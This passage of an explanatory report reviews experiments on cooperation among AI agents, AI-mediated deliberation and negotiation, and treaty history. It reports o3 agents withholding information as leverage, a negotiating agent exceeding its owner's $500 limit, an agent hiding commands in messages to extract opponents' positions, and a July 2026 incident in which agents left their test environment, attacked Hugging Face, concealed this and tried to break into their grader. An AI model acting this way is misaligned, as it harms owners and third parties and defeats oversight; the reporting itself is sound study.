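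Early tests gave conflicting evidence. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, had groups of agents manage a shared fishery, pasture or pollution problem. Few models kept the resource going, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. That suggests better reasoning would help. But in 2025 two teams found that models trained to reason before answering were less cooperative and more inclined to free-ride, according to *CoopEval* (2026). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar change in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-3.5 was more cooperative and forgiving than people are, while the more capable GPT-4 defected permanently after its partner defected once.

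### When helping costs nothing

An agent that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may only be pursuing its assigned goal, because defecting earns it more. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that incentive. They divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of the same model, which played together for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces. A public list showed who held what. Agents could send pieces without penalty and kept a copy of whatever they sent. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

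The best strategy is simply for each agent to ask for everything it needs, answer every request, and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can request pieces in one round and hand in the finished tasks in the next, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A program that followed this strategy finished 204.

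The language models fell well short of that. To test whether the agents were unwilling or unable to do better, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions of the game. In one, software requested every missing piece automatically, so the agents' main job was to share. In the other, software answered every request automatically, so the agents only had to ask for pieces and hand in their work. The table shows the tasks finished as a share of perfect play.

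| Model | Normal game | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Sharing automated (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 played almost perfectly when it could count on help, but did very badly when it had to give help. The o3 agents planned to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip", although it had no reason to bargain. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed.

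The test is less conclusive for o3-mini. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the normal game, which suggests they were willing to help, but their output fell by two thirds when software made the requests for them. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how they behaved.

Yadav and colleagues then paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the $10,000 that a finished task earned. These bonuses can add up to $4,000 on a task that needs four pieces, so the incentive is larger than it sounds. The output of o3 almost tripled, to about half of what perfect play would produce, and GPT-5-mini's rose by 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared freely, hardly changed. Explaining the best strategy in the instructions cost nothing and doubled GPT-5-mini's output, though it helped o3 less than the payments did.

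The paper's data show little relationship between capability and cooperation, although its title suggests that capability harms cooperation. The correlation between a model's general capability, as measured by people's votes on its answers, and its score in the normal game was 0.16, so capability accounted for about 2.5% of the variation. With only eight models, this result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Comparisons between models from the same company were also mixed. o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

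### Newer models in a shared orchard

Those eight models date from 2025. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two games in which the players' interests conflict. Five agents played each game five times on the same map. They could see what others nearby were doing but could not talk to them, and had to discover some of the rules by experiment.

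In the first game, agents earn points only by picking apples, and apples grow only if someone keeps a shared river clean. Cleaning takes time away from picking. Almost every model scored better on its second attempt, once its agents had worked out which tools removed which kinds of waste. After that, fewer and fewer agents cleaned. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 shared the cleaning most widely and earned the most, although they too left it to fewer agents over time.

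In the second game, a picked apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby, so agents who strip the orchard destroy it. No team kept the orchard alive for a full game. Claude Opus 5.5 made it last much longer than the others did because its agents learned to wait for apples to grow back. From the third game on, however, almost all of them decided that waiting wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do", although its rivals were copies of the same model. Like the stag hunters, the copies could all have gained from restraint but stopped expecting it from one another.

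Guo and colleagues also tested teams with one agent from each of five models. In the river game, the Claude agent kept cleaning after noticing that another agent never did. The team picked more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most. In the orchard, Claude gave up waiting, and the mixed team stripped the trees as fast as the weaker models had.

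One agent can clean a river for everyone, but it can't save a shared supply of apples by eating less itself while four others keep eating. Similarly, an AI developer can help everyone by publishing its safety research but may achieve little by slowing down alone.

These results suggest that capability helps. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which used a shared resource like those in GovSim, provides some further support. In one version of the game, groups using Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 10.8 rounds on average, and those using the smaller Haiku 4.5 lasted 7.8. GPT-5.4 Mini also outlasted the smaller Nano, and Qwen 3.5 122B lasted 9.8 rounds to the lighter Flash's 2.8. Mistral's large model did slightly worse than its small one. Only the gap between the Qwen models is large relative to the variation between runs.

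### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues tested what happens when agents can make agreements, which the agents in the orchard could not. They first had six recent models play social dilemmas once, with no chance to punish or reward anyone. All six defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned before answering.

The researchers then tried four remedies: playing repeatedly with the same partner, showing each player its partner's record, letting a neutral mediator play for anyone who delegates to it, and allowing contracts. A contract can completely solve their version of the prisoner's dilemma. Without one, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating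 then yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the partner does.

Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which agents that earned more became more common. With the remedies in place, this selection pressure increased cooperation, whereas similar pressure makes Alexander's rats give up art. Most of the agents justified their choices at least partly by self-interest, so they cooperated because they understood that it benefited them.

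This is the best experimental support for the view that AI will make agreement easier. But software enforced every contract and the mediator could not cheat, and rival governments can't count on either condition.

### Everyone on the same road

Some coordination problems require agents to make different choices. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven AI agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them, such as charging points for electric cars. In each round, every agent used a language model to predict demand and then either tried to use the resource or held back. If too many tried, the system overloaded, and the agents that had held back scored a point while the others lost one. Otherwise, the scoring was reversed.

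Johnson varied the "intelligence" of the whole population rather than comparing more capable models with less capable ones. All the models were tiny by 2026 standards, with at most 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Johnson made the population more sophisticated by mixing different models, letting agents learn from their results and letting similar agents form groups. In the simplest population, agents just flipped weighted coins. These coin-flippers overloaded the resource least often when it had room for fewer than about half of the agents. When it had room for more than half, the varied, learning agents did better and almost never overloaded it.

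Arithmetic helps explain this crossover. Johnson set each coin so that the number of agents trying would match the capacity on average. With room for two of the seven agents, more than two coin-flippers try about 32% of the time. With room for five, more than five try about 36% of the time, so their overload rate barely depends on capacity. The agents that learned and formed groups never found out the capacity. About three or four of the seven tried even when there was room for more, which is too many for two places but well within five.

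The coin-flippers thus had an advantage unrelated to their simplicity, because their coins encoded the one number the other agents lacked. Johnson's results show that variety and learning don't guarantee coordination when a resource is scarce, but not that larger models do worse. Johnson also mentions a follow-up in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 coordinated worse than the small models in the same game. That comes closer to the claim in the title but involves only three models.

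The jammed road in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment is a clearer case of agents getting in one another's way because they think alike. The researchers ran 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini as drivers choosing between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes.

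The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents then stayed on the crowded road, day after day, and their journeys averaged 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. The average journey time was about 1.6 times the best possible, above the maximum of 4/3 for drivers in a stable pattern.

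Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split and averaged 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices balanced out. Of 100 AI agents, also playing in groups of 20, 98 avoided the recommended road more than 90% of the time.

When people and agents shared the roads, the people gradually learned to take the one that the agents avoided.

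| Group of 20 drivers | Agents' average journey | People's average journey | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | – | 62 min | 62 min |
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 67 min | 57 min | 62 min |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 80 min | 44 min | 71 min |
| 20 agents | 96 min | – | 96 min |

With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys took almost twice as long as the people's. If agents drove for real owners, those owners would be the ones delayed, and most of the delay would not show in the group average.

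A shared model caused the jam only when combined with a shared message, since the same 50 copies had spread out well when they saw the tip alone. Giving agents different information also helped. Journeys averaged 71 minutes when all 20 agents in a group saw plain figures for the previous day's travel times, but 65 minutes when five of them received the tip and warning instead. Ezaki and colleagues did not mix models within a group, so their experiment can't show whether doing so would be enough to prevent crowding.

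More reasoning had no consistent effect. It cut the average journey for GPT-5.4 mini agents with the warning from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, jammed one road at the normal reasoning setting even without the warning, and their journeys averaged 92 minutes. Drivers who each flipped a fair coin would have averaged about 61. In both this game and Johnson's scarce cases, agents that tried to outguess one another did worse than coin flips would have, because they made the same guess and crowded into the same option.

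### Long memories

Memory should help agents cooperate, since they can punish a partner only for something they remember. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds each copy could see.

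Agents that could see no past rounds mostly defected, and seeing one or two usually raised cooperation sharply. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. For example, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw two past rounds but in only 21% when it saw 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma in both cases, but its cooperation rate in the public-goods game fell from 75% to 4%.

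An unforgiving strategy like the one Nash described is fragile when players make mistakes. Suppose two players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds and never forgive a defection. The chance that neither defects by accident in 80 rounds is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%. When the record of past rounds is short, agents are forced to forgive old defections because they can no longer see them.

Liu and colleagues confirmed that the record's content mattered, not just its length. They kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated, and cooperation recovered substantially. Reasoning often made the problem worse. In the game where the effect was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, the model always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Agents that reasoned tended to list past betrayals, which may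 have made retaliation easier to justify.

The researchers also retrained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about the long-term future. With an 80-round record, its cooperation in the public-goods game rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it improved in the three other games too. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the situation.

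### Does training explain the results?

Mistral-7B's improvement shows that training can change how well agents cooperate, but not what made them cooperate badly. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and finally to produce answers that earn high ratings or rewards. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Memory Curse*, compared seven families of small open models at these three stages. Letting agents see 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point after the first stage, 8 after the second and 11 after the third. Most of that increase came from learning to imitate good answers.

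The later stages of training also lowered the overall level of cooperation. In a game where players could pay to help others, models from the first stage helped in 54% of decisions when helping was most worthwhile, compared with 12% for models from the third stage. But the first-stage models may not have been more generous, because they still helped in 54% of decisions when the researchers cut the benefit by more than half. The payoffs seemed to have little effect on their choices. Later training may have taught the models to understand the game, including the fact that players do better by defecting.

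Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, blame the way developers train AI in general. Models learn from fixed text, reward sources and tests, none of which respond to what the model does. Once in use, they face people, companies and other AI systems that adapt to them. They imagine three restaurant-booking systems that learn to make fake bookings to secure seats for their users, which is the behavior their training rewards. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables sit empty at fully booked restaurants.

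Trivedi and colleagues dispute the idea that a sufficiently capable system could predict how others will react, because past data can't cover situations the system itself creates, and people change their behaviour when they know something is predicting it. Ezaki and colleagues' warning is a small example, because the agents acted on the forecast and made it false. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that competition will weed out uncooperative systems only where partners can identify each other and meet repeatedly. This agrees with the finding in *CoopEval* that repeated play works poorly when partners change.

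This argument explains why high test scores don't guarantee cooperation, but not why models trained in broadly the same way differ so much in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that they had similar strategic skill but cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's four most advanced models were all between 69% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's two newest small models were at 6.3% or below. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it could reason. Developers can therefore make models much more or less cooperative without giving up the usual training method.

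Agents can instead be trained to succeed as a group, but this has problems too. *Avalon-M1* (2026) rewarded agents for collective results and tested a small version during training. Its contributions in a public-goods game peaked after 100 training steps, collapsed by step 150 and had only partly recovered by step 200. When agents could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed close to the maximum throughout. In another test, agents divided tokens among themselves, their own team and a pool that benefited all eight agents, and the common pool never received more than 1% of the tokens. Rewarding teamwork may therefore teach agents loyalty to their team, which would help a cartel as much as a research group.

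### From small games to deployed agents

Small games are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent will cooperate. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a prisoner's dilemma with penalties, then multiplied every penalty by the same number. The scaling doesn't change which choice is best, but cooperation rates changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also depended on the language of the instructions. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after being told "You are selfish" than after being told "You are cooperative".

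Instructions and settings may also explain why experiments disagree. In a public-goods game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude agents always cooperated, Gemini agents cooperated 96% of the time and Qwen agents never did. Yet newer Gemini models were among those that always defected in the one-shot games in *CoopEval*. Cooperation can also depend on who the partner is. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT Sol 5.6 treated other agents differently depending partly on how similar they seemed to it, including whether they had similar goals.

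Yadav and colleagues think their game understates the problem, because real agents also have competing incentives and must spend resources to communicate. But real agents may coordinate better than they do in these games. Owners can correct or replace an agent that wastes their money, and agents in business can use contracts, reputations and courts, which most of these games leave out. Findings that recur in different games, such as the large effect of enforcement, are more trustworthy. Contracts worked in *CoopEval*, punishment worked in *Avalon-M1*, and payments led o3 to share.

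None of these experiments varied how much damage a failure would do, the factor that matters most for society's safety margin. In several race models, well-informed players take more care as disaster becomes more likely or more damaging. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested whether AI agents do the same, using a game in which each member of a group can pay towards preventing a shared loss. If everyone's fair share is half their money and the loss would take everything, paying benefits the group only when the loss is more than 50% likely. Most of the models looked cooperative, but they gave roughly the fair share at every level of risk, including zero, where the money was wasted.

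## Do AI tools help people agree?

Even AI agents that would strip a shared orchard might help people reach agreements, because people can reject their suggestions. Reaching an agreement involves several tasks, which the fish farmers on Alexander's lake can illustrate.

| Task | On the lake | Where researchers have tested AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finding common ground | Accept that pollution is ruining every farm | Small groups of UK residents |
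| Striking a bargain | Settle who pays for the filters | AI agents negotiating with one another, mostly over imaginary goods |
| Keeping the bargain | Leave a filter on although switching it off would earn $299 | An office market in used goods, and simulated drivers |
| Doing all this with a dangerous rival | Trust a farmer who could use the deal to take over the lake | Not in any of these experiments |

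### Finding common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 adults in the UK. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like a mediator who meets each person privately, so the members of a group never talk to one another. Each discussion takes about 15 minutes:

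1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. Another model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The group ranks the leading drafts, and everyone writes a criticism of the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the group ranks the new versions.

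People preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the others. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups chose the system's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The system wrote about 20% more words, which helped it, but people still agreed with its statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The result doesn't show that the system can beat a professional mediator.

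The discussions also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by subtracting the percentage on the minority side of a question from the percentage on the majority side. A group split 3–2 scores 20, and a group split 4–1 scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

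Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge, so mediation seems to have caused the convergence in the other groups. But views also converged in the rounds where a group preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from having any mediator, and the machine's main advantage is that it produces a draft in seconds while a person needs several minutes.

A mediator that aims for approval could ignore dissenters. In these groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and in a text analysis, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from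 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit, on which people had taken sides years before, did not move.

Critics have mostly objected to the system's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of debate, and Palomo Hernández argues that any choice of what the system should maximise involves a political judgement. These objections are strongest where people's interests conflict, because a statement that everyone can sign may hide who is losing, and weaker where everyone would gain from the same change.

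Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The Habermas Machine's results come from people who had agreed to use it.

It is also unclear whether the method works for large groups. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a system seeking the approval of thousands might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages, but they have not yet shown that this works. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that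 deliberate on their behalf.

### Striking a bargain

People can endorse a statement without giving anything up, but in a bargain they have to divide something. Several experiments have tested how well AI agents bargain for people.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair or table. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals than colder agents. They earned slightly fewer points per deal but more overall, because fewer of their negotiations broke down. Forceful agents got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal.

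In an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of these negotiations, roughly a third ended without a deal. Some failed because of the instructions entrants gave their agents. One entrant told an agent to lie and make threats, and another wrote "Be the worst negotiator possible".

Agents with more neutral instructions almost always agreed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer who knew more about customer demand. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the possible joint gains, before losses from delay. They took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers, and the game's penalty for delay took away between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. AI agents can exchange three offers in seconds, so few real deals would lose that much.

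More capable models created more value in negotiations. The best secured 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best never did. Liang and Xu recommend a program that checks that every contract is profitable before a weaker agent can sign it.

*LLM Rationalis?* concludes instead that better models do not negotiate better. It compared four models with people and found that the models stuck to extreme positions regardless of how strong their side was. The two studies measured different skills, since an agent can find a profitable contract without noticing that its opponent is desperate. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people achieved total gains similar to those of several leading models. On this evidence, AI negotiators help mainly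 by making bargaining cheaper, as Coase's argument requires, rather than by finding deals that people would miss.

Agents have to find a suitable partner before they can bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for the cheapest restaurant that served certain dishes and had features such as parking. They had to ask the restaurants' agents for some of this information. When the software gave each customer's agent the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

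The agents did worse when they had to find businesses themselves, especially when the search returned more results. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a good offer. In a real market, businesses would respond by competing on speed.

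Bansal and colleagues suspect that the design of their market contributed to these results, and newer models may search better. But Krier's plan to make bargaining easy depends on agents that can deal with millions of others at once, and the agents in this market struggled with 100.

### Do stronger agents take more?

A better agent can get its side a larger share of the gains from a deal without adding to them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded for them without further instructions. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

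Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences were 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The extra deals may have benefited both sides, but the better prices only moved money from one employee to another.

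The employees didn't notice the difference, and rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller gap in simulated shopping, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. Agents can also ignore their owners' limits. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a phone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

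But paying for a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a larger share of the gains. Liang and Xu found that greater capability helped when both models came from the same company. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. When the models came from different companies, the brand mattered more. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

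### Keeping the bargain

Most of these experiments stop when the agents agree. In one of Project Deal's four markets, however, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met and handed over the goods, including a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned. This shows that people will honour bargains that AI has made for them without asking them first. But the sums were small, the company had given everyone $100 to spend, and anyone who backed out would have had to face a colleague.

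A good agreement is harder to keep when each person gains by breaking it. In Pigou's two-road example, drivers gain by departing from the best split unless they face a toll. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) asked whether information alone could keep drivers to the best traffic pattern in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*.

In Braess's paradox, two routes lead to the same place. Each has one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers on it. If half the drivers take each route, every journey takes 1.5 hours. Suppose someone builds an instant shortcut that lets drivers use both of the *x*-hour stretches and skip the fixed ones. The first driver to try it needs only an hour, but once everyone follows, both stretches fill up and every journey takes 2 hours, half an hour longer than before the shortcut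 existed. The price of anarchy, which is the average journey time when drivers choose for themselves divided by the best achievable average, is 2/1.5, or 4/3.

The drivers in the simulation were simple programs that learned from experience which route was fastest. Before each trip, a recommender sent each driver a signal, which could be as arbitrary as a colour, and the driver learned separately which route was fastest after each signal. The recommender had access to everything the drivers had learned, so it could pick the signals most likely to keep them off the shortcut, and vary the signals to shape what the drivers learned next. With 93 signals to choose from, it brought groups of 100 to 900 drivers very close to the best possible average journey time. With only three, it did little better than no recommender, and random signals made journeys slower.

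This works only if whoever runs the recommender knows what every driver is thinking and wants what is best for the whole group. Carissimo and colleagues call the first assumption unrealistic, and they warn that nothing prevents an operator from using the same method to steer people towards some other goal.

The drivers also haven't agreed to anything. When journeys take 1.5 hours, a driver who took the shortcut would still arrive in one hour, so the recommender works by making the shortcut seem worse than it is. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that the recommender would fail with drivers who eventually learn what is best for themselves. If so, it would become less effective as the drivers' AI improved, and it would be least likely to work on governments, whose intelligence services can tell them what they would gain by cheating.

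### Rivals with a lot to lose

The bargaining results apply best to companies that trade under contract. Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small purchases with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu. Such a company can survive a few bad deals, and it can sue a supplier that breaks an agreement. A government that signs a bad arms treaty may not get another chance, so a high average score is weak evidence that it should trust an AI negotiator.

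An AI treaty negotiator would also have to keep its bargaining position secret. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that claimed the most value got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions by hiding commands in its messages. The overall winner had instructions to guard against such attacks. A treaty negotiator would face a rival state's hackers, who have far more time and skill than most of the competition's entrants.

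Friendliness may not help much either if one side is far stronger. Jared Curhan, who helped run the competition, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side behaves. If two governments know that the better agent tends to get more, the one with the weaker AI has a reason to refuse to use agents, even when both would gain from a deal.

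Results on finding common ground are harder to apply to rivals, because the people who used the Habermas Machine had little reason to lie about their opinions. Suppose two governments, like the stag hunters, each need to be more than 75% sure that the other will cooperate before doing so themselves, but are only 60% sure. An AI mediator drafts a joint statement that both are happy to sign. If a government that plans to cheat would sign as readily as an honest one, the signature is no evidence of honesty, and each government remains only 60% sure of the other. Like the confidential auditor, the statement would help only if it screened out more than half of the cheats. It might do so if signing were risky for a cheat, for example because it gave inspectors access to both countries' laboratories.

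## Do companies and states hold back when stakes rise?

A country that plans to cheat can still sign an agreement, so what countries do after signing is better evidence of restraint. Ozone loss and climate change looked like similar environmental problems, but they led to treaties with very different results.

### Ozone and climate

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Within three years, the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Every country has now joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over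 Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

Industrialised countries promised in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States has joined and left that agreement twice.

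The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared what the two protocols offered the United States in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). By the estimates he cites, the Montreal Protocol on ozone would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, largely by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Cutting CFCs was the better choice whatever others did, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Kyoto would have cost it about $325 billion for benefits of only $12 billion, although later studies put the damage from climate change much higher.

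| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Chemical companies could sell replacements within a few years | Expensive in 1997, though solar power has since become cheap |
| Who had to change | A small number of chemical companies and their customers | Almost every company and household |
| Checking | Few factories to inspect, and air samples can reveal cheating | Countries mostly report their own emissions |
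| Cost of staying out | Members would not trade CFCs with outsiders | None under the Paris Agreement |

The ozone negotiators also improved the incentives they started with. Rich members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The treaty took effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of CFC use had ratified it, so the first to sign did not risk acting alone. The contract for Alexander's lake, which binds nobody until every farmer has signed, works the same way.

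Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Discovery took about six years, which was slow but early enough to protect the ozone layer.

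An agreement to slow AI would involve few parties, like the ozone treaty, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But it would be costly, like the climate treaties, because those companies have no substitute product to sell. Secret training also can't be detected from air samples, as emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals can.

### The campaign to slow AI in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers pause together. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that in only four years AI had gone from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

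The danger became more concrete in July, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. They attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but other developers, including Anthropic, had similar, less serious incidents.

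Late that month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

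John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Players in an assurance game need this kind of knowledge before they can cooperate.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the United States might do well to start by slowing its own companies. They expected this to slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker methods to steal. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their speed for a year while Chinese developers carry on. The Americans make six months of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead disappears. But if half of Chinese progress comes from American models and methods, that half also slows to half speed. The Chinese then make nine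 months of progress, and the Americans keep a three-month lead.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC there was a strong chance that everyone could soon die if progress did not slow down. Days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

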